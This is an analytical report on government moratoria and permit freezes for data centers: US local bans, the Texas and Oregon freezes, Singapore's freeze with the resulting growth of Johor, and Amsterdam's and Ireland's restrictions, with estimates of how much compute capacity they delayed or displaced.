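In September 2026, SemiAnalysis found roughly 20 GW of planned capacity in areas with local restrictions and estimated that only 1.5 GW of it faced delay, according to the firm's later report *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026). In October it raised the estimate to about 2.3 GW of 21 GW, with all the delayed capacity in three projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The October figure leaves out a statewide permit freeze in Texas. SemiAnalysis expected 38 GW to come online in the United States in 2027.

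| Capacity facing delay | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 GW (September estimate) | 20 GW in restricted areas | 7.5% |
| 2.3 GW (October estimate) | 21 GW in restricted areas | 11% |
| 2.3 GW (October estimate) | 38 GW of expected US additions in 2027 | 6% |

The last row assumes all three projects were due in 2027. If one was due later, the 2027 share is smaller.

The other projects avoid moratoria because of their site, permit or timing. Many moratoria cover places where nobody has proposed a data center, so they raise the count of moratoria without delaying any known project. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes several. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium although it had received no proposal. Independence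 County, Arkansas, which also had no proposal, stopped data centers through 2031.

In other places there is a project, but the developer already has the kind of approval that the moratorium stops officials from issuing, or has some other protection. Some developers won't need the approval until the moratorium is over. For example, if a county stops issuing building permits for one year from June 2026, a developer who is still negotiating for electric power and planned to request a permit in the fall of 2027 loses no time.

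An audit of known projects misses any that developers never announced because a moratorium deterred them. Developers had approached communities neighboring Harpersville, for example, and one developer might have considered Harpersville next. Deterring that developer would affect Harpersville's residents but matter less for total compute, because a developer at such an early stage has spent little on the site and can choose another town or country. The omission would become important if so many places adopted moratoria that developers ran out of suitable sites with available power.

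SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells the *Datacenter Industry Model*, a database of more than 5,000 facilities, to hyperscalers (the largest cloud computing companies), chip vendors and investors. These customers lose money if a forecast is wrong in either direction, which is a reason to trust the work. But the firm has publicly defended a high forecast against skeptics, and outsiders can't easily repeat an audit based on data it sells. Its method is still better suited to this question than a count of ordinances. After news outlets spread a claim that half of the capacity due in 2026 would be late or canceled, *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) urged people to go through every filing.

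### How much capacity is due in 2027

Davis and Olson, crediting SemiAnalysis, write that the industry may add more than 50 GW in 2027. That forecast is global, although they cite it in a passage about development in the United States. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) compares it with the capacity of all the world's data centers through 2024, and Barkin and colleagues also call it global. They put additions in the 20 leading US states at 33.8 GW, which fits a national total of 38 GW. Dividing the delayed 2.3 GW by 50 GW would give 4.6 percent and understate the effect on the United States by about a quarter.

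SemiAnalysis's forecast may be too high. Brad Gerstner, an investor at Altimeter, guessed that about 25 GW would get built worldwide in 2027, when SemiAnalysis was forecasting 43 GW. Sightline, another research firm, reported much lower numbers for earlier years, with nearly 6 GW coming online in 2025 and 5 GW under construction for 2026, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). In June SemiAnalysis expected the US to add 21 GW in 2026. The two firms may define capacity differently, and Sightline published its count in February, so it excludes projects that started construction later in the year. If US additions in 2027 were only half what SemiAnalysis expected, the delayed share would double to about 12 percent, which is still modest.

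In mid-November, SemiAnalysis pushed back its expected dates for 5.8 GW of US capacity that had been due between the second half of 2027 and the first half of 2028, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion*. EconoTimes doesn't say how much of the delay moratoria caused, though it reports that regulatory setbacks further reduced the capacity expected for 2028. Slower revenue growth at the leading AI labs and reduced financing for AI infrastructure mattered more to the revision. SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of worldwide spending on AI chips in 2028 by 28 percent. Lenders and customers have probably done more than local moratoria to slow the expected growth of compute.

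### Data Center Watch's $130 billion

Data Center Watch, which tracks local fights over data centers, gives a much more alarming figure. It reported that protesters blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion from January through March 2026, the most in any quarter since it began tracking in 2023, according to Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026). Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, an AI intelligence firm, and sells its quarterly reports to buyers who want to know about political risk, so it has a reason to look hard for projects in trouble.

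The $130 billion and the 2.3 GW can both be right because they measure different things. In its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, Data Center Watch described its scope as projects held up "amid permitting or regulatory challenges, primarily driven by organized activist groups". That definition doesn't require a moratorium. If residents persuade a council to refuse a single rezoning request, the project belongs in Data Center Watch's total, but SemiAnalysis has no reason to include it in an audit of moratoria.

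Data Center Watch also counts delayed projects together with blocked ones, so a campus that loses three months to an extra hearing adds its full price to the total, just as an abandoned campus does. News outlets often drop the distinction. In their headlines, Ars Technica called the projects blocked and Tom's Hardware called them "successfully blocked". The distinction matters a lot for estimating lost compute, because a data center that opens three months late and then runs for many years loses little of its lifetime output.

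The $130 billion total is difficult to convert into capacity because some announced prices may exclude the computers. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt, which includes $30 billion for computers, $130 billion would buy about 3 GW. If all the announced prices excluded computers, it would buy about 9 GW. The 75 projects would then average between about 40 and 120 MW, compared with nearly 770 MW for the three that SemiAnalysis identified. Data Center Watch is apparently recording many disputes over fairly small projects.

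One huge project can also change such a total. Davis and Olson report that Project Jupiter, a $165 billion development in New Mexico, faced delays from local opposition, permitting problems and difficulties with its power supply. Its price exceeds the $130 billion total for all 75 projects. Because its delays had several causes, attributing the whole amount to local opposition would overstate what opponents achieved.

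A Bloomberg story linked in Data Center Watch's September briefing put the value of projects disrupted in the second quarter of 2026 at $68 billion, about half the first-quarter total, even though local governments adopted 173 moratoria in June. Data Center Watch's totals don't measure moratoria, but the value of disrupted projects would probably have risen if new moratoria were immediately stopping large projects. The drop is consistent with SemiAnalysis's finding that most of the new measures didn't affect projects already under way, though one quarter is weak evidence because a few large projects can change the total so much.

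### The freezes in Texas and Oregon

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered the state's utility regulator and its grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), to audit every data center's request for a grid connection. Projects that failed to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community could be refused access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). ERCOT later said it would survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*).

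The order created a de facto moratorium because new connections stopped during the audit. Walton (2026) reported in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* that officials were concerned the pause could affect ERCOT's long-term forecast of electricity demand.

A developer without a grid connection could still generate power on site, for example with gas turbines. This is increasingly common, and SemiAnalysis expected on-site equipment to power well over half of new US data centers from 2028 onward. But such equipment needs environmental permits, and on September 21 Abbott told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to stop approving permits related to data centers. The order extended the freeze to projects that had planned to do without the grid. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) describes it as the latest in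 a series of steps to slow development before the November election.

The environmental freeze was supposed to last until the audit was complete, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026). ERCOT set December 10 as its target for filing the report. Barkin and colleagues pointed out that the report would not reopen permitting by itself, because the state would still have to decide to resume it and then approve each permit. They also expected Abbott to wait for a separate review of water use.

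The commission may not have stopped permitting completely. Baddour (2026), in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*, described a report by FracTracker and the advocacy group Public Citizen that identified 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order. The commission said it was complying with the directive, according to Foxhall (2026), in *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*. The count doesn't show how much capacity the actions allowed, since an action might concern anything from a minor step to a whole power plant. But the dispute suggests that an announced freeze may not stop everything it appears to cover.

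Oregon Governor Tina Kotek had already banned projects involving state land when she expanded the freeze by asking the state's environmental regulator to pause air and water-discharge permits. DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* called this step a de facto moratorium. Barkin and colleagues date the expansion to October 9, and the pause runs through July 1, 2027, almost nine months.

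These two freezes came too late to stop most of the capacity due to open in 2027. By November 1, about three quarters of the 33.8 GW due that year in the 20 leading states was already under construction. Freezes could stop much more of the capacity forecast for 2028. Barkin and colleagues expected US additions of 62.2 GW that year and noted that construction had not started on most of it. Texas accounted for close to 30 percent, or about 18 GW, roughly eight times the capacity that more than 300 local moratoria had delayed.

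As a rough estimate, if 18 GW were due to open evenly over 2028, a two-month delay to every project would push about 3 GW into 2029, and an eight-month delay would push about 12 GW. The actual effect would be smaller, because some developers already have their permits and others have slack in their schedules. But even a short freeze in Texas could delay more capacity than all the local moratoria combined.

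State freezes also apply where local governments, such as Texas counties, have little power to act. Bommarito lists Virginia and Pennsylvania as states that prohibit local moratoria altogether. Loudoun County, Virginia, the largest data center market in the world, had concluded that it could not lawfully impose a blanket moratorium. Its board nevertheless voted in September 2026 to pause new applications, according to a headline carried alongside DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. A developer can avoid a county moratorium by moving a few miles, but avoiding a state freeze requires finding land and power in another state. A state freeze can also stop projects that have county approval but still need a state environmental permit.

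### After the November elections

Before the elections, Barkin and colleagues compared the positions of 20 nominees. Nine wanted a pause on new construction, and 11 wanted conditions such as payment for grid upgrades or fuller disclosure of water use. The split was about even by party. If pause supporters won in every state where one was running, those states would contain roughly 30 GW of capacity planned for 2028. If the less restrictive candidates won, the figure would fall to 5.7 GW. Texas accounted for more than half of the 30 GW, so its election mattered most.

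Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised a stricter policy, a moratorium until the legislature passed a law that gives communities a voice, protects household utility bills and ends tax incentives for data centers. Both candidates had promised restrictions, so the result doesn't show whether voters wanted more building or less. Data Center Watch had also found limited evidence that positions on data centers consistently decide elections.

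Texas had resumed environmental permits within two weeks of the vote, Foxhall (2026) reported on November 17 in *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*. Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) described this as the end of Abbott's earlier directive. The freeze had lasted about eight weeks and ended more than three weeks before ERCOT was due to file the report that was supposed to come first. The stated condition for lifting the freeze had little force because the governor could withdraw his directive as quickly as he had issued it.

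Developers in Texas now have a strong reason to get permits before Hinojosa takes office in January 2027. The regular legislative session runs from January 12 to May 31. If she imposed a moratorium in late January and kept it through the session, it would last about four months. If she kept it until new laws took effect in late summer, it would last about seven. Under the same simple assumptions as before, that would delay 6 to 10 GW of Texas capacity beyond 2028. A rush to get permits before January would reduce that amount.

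## Case history: Singapore's data center freeze and the growth of Johor

Most US data center moratoria are too recent to show where blocked projects end up. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and resumed approvals, in small amounts, after 2022. Over the same years Johor, the Malaysian state just across the border, went from almost no data centers to about as much capacity as Singapore. *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, called Johor the overwhelming beneficiary of the freeze and put the benefit at $35 billion. Part of Johor's growth came from Singapore, but more than nine tenths of the capacity operating in Johor in mid-2026 had opened after 2023, when Singapore was already awarding capacity again.

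### How Singapore stopped approvals without a statute

In the five years to early 2021, Singapore approved 14 data centers on industrial state land, with a total capacity of 768 MW. In the previous five years it had approved 12, with 307 MW, the Ministry of Trade and Industry told parliament in its *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021). The average project had doubled in size, from about 26 MW to 55 MW. Data centers used around 7 percent of the country's electricity, and Singapore generated 96 percent of its electricity from natural gas, DatacenterDynamics reported in January 2022. The growth in data centers threatened the government's climate commitments, and the country had little land for solar farms.

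Singapore's government used its position as a landlord to impose a de facto moratorium across the whole country. It stopped releasing state land for data centers and stopped companies from developing new ones on state land they already had. This required no new statute, and the ministry's account gives no end date. Officials told the industry in 2019, but in February 2021 an opposition member of parliament, Louis Chua, was still asking whether a moratorium existed. Zoning seems to have played no part. According to the law firm Reed Smith, data centers count as an industrial use that developers can build in several kinds of business zone.

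Projects approved before the freeze could still go ahead, according to Bruno Lopez, head of the operator ST Telemedia Global Data Centres, in iTNews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand*. In January 2025 Singapore still had 357 MW under construction or committed, according to *Johor-Singapore Special Economic Zone* (2025) by the data center tracking firm DC Byte. "Committed" means that a developer has secured what the project needs but has not started building, or has a powered but unfitted shell. Singapore had awarded only about 80 MW since the freeze, so most of the remaining 277 MW presumably dates from before it.

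Even so, space became scarce. By 2022 the vacancy rate was below 2 percent and prices had been rising since 2020, according to a report by the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield, cited by iTNews Asia. For *Green FinTech and Data Centres in Singapore*, Chow, Lai and Liu (2023) interviewed 31 people in and around the industry. All who commented on the freeze were frustrated by it and said it had raised costs considerably for operators and clients. Customers with sensitive data, or with services that need very fast responses, had little choice but to pay. Interviewees expected less demanding work, such as storage, video streaming and social media, to move to cheaper neighboring countries.

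Chow and colleagues listed AI among the work that would stay in Singapore. Two years later, DC Byte's *SIJORI Growth Triangle* (2025) distinguished between AI services, some of which need to be close to their users, and energy-intensive training clusters, which might continue to move to neighboring markets. Training can take place far from the model's users, so it is among the easiest kinds of computing to relocate. That makes leakage a bigger problem for a pause on AI training than for a freeze on, say, stock exchange servers.

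### From a freeze to a quota

On January 11, 2022, trade minister Gan Kim Yong told parliament that the government had finished its review. Singapore still welcomed data centers but would be "more selective" (MTI, *Written reply to PQ on data centres*, 2022). Officials then proposed approving at most three projects of 10 to 30 MW each (Global Compliance News, *Singapore pilot call for application to build green data centres*, 2022), for a total of 60 MW (DatacenterDynamics, *Dissecting Singapore's pilot for green data centers*).

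The Economic Development Board (EDB) and the technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), opened a pilot competition in July 2022. IMDA's *Summary of Pilot DC-CFA Key Parameters & Criteria* (2022) required applicants to present a plan to cut carbon emissions and to show that their data center would be efficient, could strengthen Singapore as a hub for data traffic, and would bring other business, such as research. The main efficiency measure was power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a data center uses divided by the energy its computers use. A PUE of 1.3, the highest the pilot allowed, means that cooling and other overheads add 30 percent to the computers' consumption.

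The agencies received more than 20 proposals and raised the total to about 80 MW, according to EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of pilot Data Centre* (2023). EDB said it aimed to allocate more within 12 to 18 months. EDB's *Singapore to expand data centre capacity by at least one-third* describes the roadmap the government published in May 2024, which promised at least 300 MW more in the next few years and another 200 MW for operators using green energy. The 300 MW was consistent with a plan for national emissions to peak in 2028, according to MTI's *Written reply to PQ on Electricity consumption when data centres' capacities rise* (2025). But the roadmap did not award any capacity, and the next competition did not open until December 2025, nearly two and a half years after the pilot results.

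That second call was stricter. Withers' *Singapore's second data centre call for application* lists a maximum PUE of 1.25 and a national efficiency standard for the computers themselves. At least half the power had to come from green sources such as biomethane, low-carbon hydrogen or solar panels on the building, according to Morgan Lewis' *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call* (2026). EDB published the results in August 2026 in *Four data centre proposals selected as part of second data centre* (2026).

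| | Pilot call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | July 2022 | December 2025 |
| Results | July 2023 | August 2026 |
| Capacity awarded | About 80 MW | 200 MW, in four equal shares |
| Maximum PUE | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| Green power | A plan to decarbonize | At least 50 percent |
| Proposals | More than 20 | More than 20 |
| Winners | AirTrunk with ByteDance, Equinix, GDS, Microsoft | Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel, ST Telemedia |

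The winners of the second call must build on Jurong Island, an industrial site where the state is developing a low-carbon data center park. EDB and IMDA will review whether to hold another call in 18 to 24 months, that is, in 2028.

Singapore thus replaced an open-ended freeze with a quota. From January 2022 to August 2026 it awarded 280 MW, or about 61 MW a year, down from about 154 MW a year before the freeze. No law fixes the quota, and the agencies decide when to offer more capacity and how much. The quota prevented the catch-up building that might be expected after a three-year halt. Developers clearly had projects waiting, but more than four in five proposals failed in each round.

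Winning projects also take years to open. DayOne, formerly the international arm of GDS, broke ground on a 20 MW data center under its 2023 award and expected the first phase to be ready in 2026, according to News Hub Asia's *Singapore’s DayOne breaks ground on first hyperscale data centre in Singapore*.

The quota limits power capacity but not the amount of computing done with it. Both calls favored proposals that would bring AI computing to Singapore, and the second rewarded liquid cooling, which dense AI hardware often needs. Epoch AI estimates 584,000 H100-equivalents on 473 MW for DayOne's Johor campus. With similar hardware, the 200 MW would support nearly 250,000. A government that wanted less AI computing could use the same kind of competition, but it would have to favor different proposals.

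### Capacity in Singapore and Johor

The yearly figures come from several firms and official bodies, so small differences between neighboring years mean little. The Singapore figures come from the ministry for 2021, DC Byte for the end of 2024, and the property consultancy Knight Frank for 2026, as reported in TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens*. For Johor, DC Byte's *Data Centres in Johor* (2024) implies a total of about 16 MW in 2019, including planned projects. AMRO, an international organization that monitors East Asian economies, puts working capacity at almost zero in 2020 and 397 MW in 2024 in *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026). The property consultancy JLL gives 10 MW for 2021. The figures for 2023, 2025 and 2026 come from Cushman & Wakefield, as reported by Yaacob (2026) in *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction*.

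| Year | Singapore, working MW | Johor, working MW |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Below 1,000 (inferred) | At most 16 |
| 2020 | Below 1,000 (inferred) | Almost zero |
| 2021 | About 1,000 | 10 |
| 2022 | 1,000 to 1,072 (inferred) | 10 to 94 (inferred) |
| 2023 | 1,000 to 1,072 (inferred) | 94 |
| 2024 | 1,072 | 397 |
| 2025 | 1,072 to 1,118 (inferred) | About 900 |
| Mid-2026 | 1,118 | 1,110 |

The 2025 figure for Johor may be a little high, because AMRO puts all of Malaysia at 0.86 to 1 GW at the end of that year. EDB gave a higher figure for Singapore, 1.4 GW, in May 2024. That is close to DC Byte's total of 1.429 GW for working, under-construction and committed capacity, so it probably includes data centers that had not yet opened.

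Growth looks much larger when measured by announcements. By mid-2025 DC Byte counted 5.8 GW of total capacity in Johor, but only 8 percent of it was operating, and 60 percent was at an early stage and still lacked some of what it needed to go ahead. Using announced projects to measure leakage would therefore count many data centers that may never be built.

### Other reasons for Johor's growth

Some operators went to Johor because they could not build in Singapore. In 2022 JLL's Chris Street told iTNews Asia that operators were looking at Johor and Batam, a nearby Indonesian island, as alternatives to investing directly in Singapore. GDS had announced 54 MW in Johor and 28 MW in Batam, and Yondr, a Dutch operator, planned 200 MW in Johor. Sea, a Singapore internet company that already used data centers there, became the anchor tenant of a large one in Johor.

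But Johor had other attractions. Malaysia's average electricity price was the lowest among the five large Southeast Asian economies that AMRO compared, its grid had spare generating capacity, and it offered generous tax allowances. Singapore was the second most expensive place in the world to build a data center in 2025, according to a ranking that Morgan Lewis cites. Some large campuses would probably have gone to Johor even if Singapore had never stopped approving data centers, because Johor's typical campus of 200 to 300 MW is hard to fit on a crowded island.

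Southeast Asia's data center industry also had reasons to grow that did not depend on the freeze. The AI boom followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022, ten months after Singapore announced its reopening, and raised demand for computing everywhere. The United States had barred Chinese companies from importing advanced chips directly since 2022, and *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) says they reportedly turned to renting computing power in the region. *The Rise of Johor as a Data Centre Hub* (Rajah & Tann, 2024) notes that the rivalry between the United States and China also encouraged Western companies to expand there.

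The timing supports these other explanations. By Cushman & Wakefield's figures, Johor had 94 MW in 2023 and 1,110 MW in mid-2026, so about 92 percent of the later total opened after 2023. According to Epoch AI, for example, workers began clearing the land for DayOne's campus in June 2023, almost a year after Singapore's pilot call had opened. The campus had about 50 MW by the end of 2024 and 240 MW in January 2026, and has since reached 473 MW. The same company is building 20 MW in Singapore. This contrast also shows how limited Singapore's reopening was, since a company that wanted hundreds of megawatts still had to build elsewhere.

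### An estimate of the leakage rate

Wong Wai Meng, chairman of the industry body SGTech, said in 2022 that Singapore had given up about 200 MW of additional capacity during the moratorium. Three more years of approvals at the earlier pace of 154 MW a year would have added about 460 MW. The second figure is probably the better measure of blocked construction because demand was growing, but it assumes that Singapore could have found the land and power.

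Most of the data centers that Singapore would have approved between 2019 and 2022 would have opened between 2021 and 2024, so the natural comparison for the capacity Singapore lost is the capacity operating in Johor at the end of 2024. A stricter count would end in 2023, which excludes most of the projects driven by the AI boom.

| Johor capacity credited to the freeze | Leakage if Singapore lost 460 MW | Leakage if Singapore lost 200 MW |
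|---|---|---|
| 94 MW (all that was working in 2023) | 20% | 47% |
| 199 MW (half of what was working at the end of 2024) | 43% | 99% |
| 397 MW (all that was working at the end of 2024) | 86% | 199% |

A reasonable range is 20 to 85 percent. The top is hard to believe because it assumes that cheap power, tax allowances and Chinese demand brought nothing to Johor before 2025. The figure could also be below 20 percent, since Johor might have attracted some of its first 94 MW anyway. The 199 percent in the last cell must include some projects that were not relocated.

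The quota continued to block projects after 2022, which complicates this. At the old pace, Singapore would have approved about 1,075 MW between mid-2019 and mid-2026. It approved 280 MW, counting the August awards, which leaves a shortfall of about 800 MW. Johor's 1,110 MW is about 140 percent of that shortfall. If the restrictions caused half of Johor's growth, the leakage rate over the whole period would be about 70 percent, but nobody has measured the share they caused.

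We can't observe how Johor would have grown without the freeze. Comparing similar places, some next to a freeze and some not, would help separate the effect of the freeze from that of the boom, but the region offers only rough comparisons. Batam is also close to Singapore and stood to gain from the same freeze, yet DC Byte counted just 8 MW operating there in mid-2025, so being near a freeze was clearly not enough to create a hub. Thailand, which doesn't border Singapore, had 859 MW under construction in mid-2026, compared with 1,039 MW in all of Malaysia, so large-scale building can take off without a freeze next door. The case does establish that an industry can replace a comparable amount of lost capacity just across a border within about five years, if land and power are available there.

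The capacity that moved to Johor is unlikely to return to Singapore, according to DC Byte's *Singapore Data Centre Market Snapshot*. Lifting a moratorium lets new projects start but doesn't reverse leakage once the data centers have been built elsewhere.

### Johor's own limits on water, power and approvals

Johor has begun to restrict data centers for much the same reasons as Singapore. According to AMRO, it rejected around 30 percent of the applications it received between June and October 2024, mostly because operators had not shown that they would use resources sustainably. A national change to electricity tariffs in July 2025 was likely to raise data centers' bills by 10 to 14 percent.

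Concern about the water supply led to stronger measures. In November 2025 state officials asked investors to postpone water-cooled expansions for at least 18 months, until mid-2027 (Kamil, 2025, *Johor Data Centres Told To Postpone Expansions Until 2027*). A few days later the state stopped approving Tier 1 and Tier 2 data centers, which have more basic infrastructure and can use up to 50 million liters of water a day (The Star, 2025, *Malaysia’s data centre hub tightens approvals on water worries*). New projects also increasingly need renewable energy. In October 2026 a federal minister warned that states sometimes approved projects without considering how much water was available (Alhadjri, 2026, *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*).

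Johor's limit on drinking water for data centers changes how operators cool their machines and may raise their costs, but it doesn't cap computing. The state's chief minister said in November 2026 that it had approved 21 million liters a day of treated water for data centers, out of 73 million that developers had first requested, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Only 21mil litres per day of treated water approved for data centres* (2026). By AMRO's rule of thumb, 100 MW of data centers need about 4.2 million liters a day, so 21 million would supply only 500 MW, less than half of what Johor already runs. But the 19 data centers in operation use just 1.05 percent of the state's treated water, according to The Star's *Data centres use just over 1% of Johor's treated water output* (2026). Operators can use less of it by recycling wastewater or using closed cooling circuits. AirTrunk is helping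 to build a recycled-water system for its Johor campuses, and the Chinese operator ZDATA told Reuters that it runs on treated wastewater alone.

So far construction has accelerated. Johor opened 212 MW in the first half of 2026, and the capacity under construction rose from 315 to 602 MW, by Cushman & Wakefield's count. Johor probably approved many of these projects before it tightened its rules. It had approved 51 projects by the time it announced the Tier 1 and Tier 2 ban, according to TechNave's *Johor cancels plans for data centres*. Cushman & Wakefield expects the new requirements to slow future approvals, and new US export rules on chips could reduce Chinese demand. If Johor becomes harder to build in, developers can go elsewhere. Nicholas Tuan, an analyst at the property firm Savills, told Reuters that inquiries about Thailand were already increasing and that developers were building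 larger campuses in the south of the country.

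## Case histories: planning and grid freezes in Amsterdam and Dublin

Singapore's government could stop data centers because it owned the land they needed. Amsterdam and Dublin, two of Europe's main data center hubs, used other means. Amsterdam paused building permits in 2019, and from 2021 Ireland's energy regulator made new grid connections very hard to get. Data centers in both countries kept growing for years, largely because developers already held permits and contracts.

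### The 2019 halt in Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer

Before the halt, Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer, the municipality around Schiphol airport, had little say over where data centers were built. The Dutch trade news site Computable reported that existing zoning plans allowed data centers on many sites and that grid companies were legally obliged to supply them. DCD's *Amsterdam pauses data center building* cites figures from the Dutch Data Center Association, a trade body, showing that the region's industry had grown by nearly 20 percent in a year, to 771 MW.

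On July 11, 2019, the councils of Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer each adopted a preparatory decision, a Dutch planning tool that freezes the existing situation while a municipality writes a new zoning plan. Gemeente Haarlemmermeer's *Voorbereidingsbesluit Datacenters* (2019), the official notice, covered the whole municipality for one year. Officials had to put building permit applications on hold, and nobody could appeal. The halt didn't affect projects already under way, according to the Dutch Data Center Association's *The impact of the temporary halt of new data centers* (2019). Dutch law limits such a decision to one year, so it could not overrun as the halt at Lake Tahoe did, although Amsterdam adopted another one in 2023.

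In 2020 Amsterdam replaced the halt with zones and a power cap. The city would allow new data centers only in four existing clusters and limit their average growth to 67 megavolt-amperes (MVA) a year until 2030, according to Computable's *Amsterdam beperkte groei datacenters mogelijk* (2020). (For a data center, 1 MVA of grid connection is roughly 1 MW.) Operators also had to supply waste heat to warm homes. Haarlemmermeer allowed 550 MVA of growth by 2030, on top of the data centers that already had permits, according to Stibbe's *Increasing control of data centre locations*.

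Together, these caps would have let the industry almost triple by 2030, according to Computer Weekly's *Amsterdam to open environmental talks with datacentres*. The two municipalities' yearly limits, 67 and 70 MVA, totaled slightly more than the roughly 125 MW the region had added in the year before the halt. In Amsterdam alone, data centers' contracted power rose from 60 MW in 2010 to 150 MW in 2024, according to the city's current policy document, Gemeente Amsterdam (2026). That is less than 7 MW a year, about a tenth of what the cap allowed. The comparison is rough because the cap applied to the size of connections, and a customer may contract for less than its connection can carry.

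A newcomer would still have found it hard to build. Computer Weekly reported that the 2020 policy in effect extended the city's suspension of permits by five years. This was apparently because projects agreed earlier had first claim on the allowance. According to the city's policy document, no building plans had emerged since 2020 beyond those the city already knew about. A cap that looks generous can thus keep out new entrants while projects already planned use it up.

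### Amsterdam's second halt and permanent ban

In October 2023 TenneT, which runs the national high-voltage grid, announced that its network in the province of North Holland was full. Amsterdam's council adopted a second preparatory decision the following month. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Kennisgeving Voorbereidingsbesluit datacenters* (2023) capped existing initiatives at 350 MVA and required anything beyond that to demonstrably serve the city's interest.

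The council made the restriction permanent in June 2025 with Gemeente Amsterdam's *Vaststellen van het bestemmingsplan Datacenters Amsterdam* (2025). The city's policy changed from allowing growth up to 670 MVA to "no, unless". It now bans new data centers and expansions with both more than 2,000 square meters of floor space and a connection above 5 MVA. In the four clusters, developers can seek an exception only if they had applied or begun formal preliminary talks before December 28, 2023. This cutoff does not apply in Weesp, a town that merged with Amsterdam in 2022.

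Four applications filed before the cutoff remained under the old rules, according to NL Times' *Amsterdam not allowing any more data centers in the municipality* (2025). Building on older plans also continued, and in 2025 the regional environmental agency granted the operator Global Switch a permit for work that included new data halls and a substation (Omgevingsdienst Noordzeekanaalgebied's *Vergunning verleend* (2025)).

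The trade body called the second halt "symbol politics", because the full grid was already blocking growth (Dutch Data Center Association's *DDA disapproves establishment decision by Municipality of Amsterdam*). It had a point about the next few years, since TenneT can in principle offer big users no new or larger connections until about 2032, which leaves few additional projects for a zoning ban to stop. But the city was also planning for later years. By limiting data centers, it expects to avoid building three substations and to keep 21,000 square meters free for housing and other purposes.

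The city will consider more data centers again in 2030, according to NL Times, or from 2035, according to Computable. The review date doesn't depend on the grid, so the ban may end before or after the grid shortage that prompted it.

### Zeewolde and the national limit on hyperscale data centers

The largest dispute outside the capital was over Meta's plan for a 200 MW campus at Zeewolde, east of Amsterdam. It would have been the largest in the Netherlands and would have used more power than all of Amsterdam's data centers had under contract in 2024. Meta had planning permission but still needed to buy part of the land from the national government, and the Dutch Senate opposed the project. Lawmakers decided not to sell, Meta gave up in 2022, and the site later lost its data center zoning, according to DCD's *The ongoing impact of Amsterdam's data center moratorium*.

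On February 16, 2022, the Dutch national government halted new hyperscale data centers, the very large kind that usually serve one company. It renewed the halt twice and turned it into a lasting rule on January 1, 2024. The rule applies only to data centers with both a built-up floor area of more than 10 hectares and a connection of at least 70 MW. It exempts parts of the municipalities of Het Hogeland, in Groningen, and Hollands Kroon, in North Holland. Data centers that already existed or had permission were also exempt, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Challenges in the Dutch data center market*.

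These conditions still allow large projects, such as three 85-meter towers in Amsterdam's western port area. The British developer Pure DC is building them, and Microsoft will be the only tenant, according to Techzine's *Microsoft leases new hyperscale data center in Amsterdam*. Techzine reported that Pure DC had got around the national ban by dividing the project into three permits, but the housing minister rejected this explanation in *Vragen van de leden Kostić en Teunissen* (Boekholt-O’Sullivan, 2026). Together the towers will draw 99 MW, well above the power threshold, but they cover only 2.2 hectares, so the ban would not apply even if they were counted as one data center.

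At the same density, a developer could build almost 450 MW on 10 hectares without triggering the ban. The rule was meant to save both land and power, but it applies only to projects that exceed both thresholds, so a developer can avoid it by building upward.

The towers would also have escaped because of their timing. The building permit application for Pure DC's project dates from December 2019, in the middle of Amsterdam's first halt. The permit was granted in November 2020, four months after that halt ended and a month before the council adopted its new policy. The project's grid capacity had also been contracted before the shortage began, so it could not go to homes or schools instead. The lower house's record, Tweede Kamer's *Vragen Grinwis*, shows that the previous housing minister, Mona Keijzer, told parliament in January 2026 that the government would owe damages if it withdrew the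 permit. In April the towers were still unbuilt and opponents were appealing their environmental permits, but the building permit, by then more than five years old, had remained valid through the national halt of 2022 and the city's second halt in 2023.

### Ireland's grid policy from 2021

Ireland restricted power instead of land. In November 2021 its regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), told the electricity system operators to offer a data center a connection only if this was consistent with the system's needs. The CRU rejected a moratorium as inappropriate and contrary to government policy. But the criteria were so hard to meet that they amounted to a de facto moratorium, according to *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections* by the law firm William Fry.

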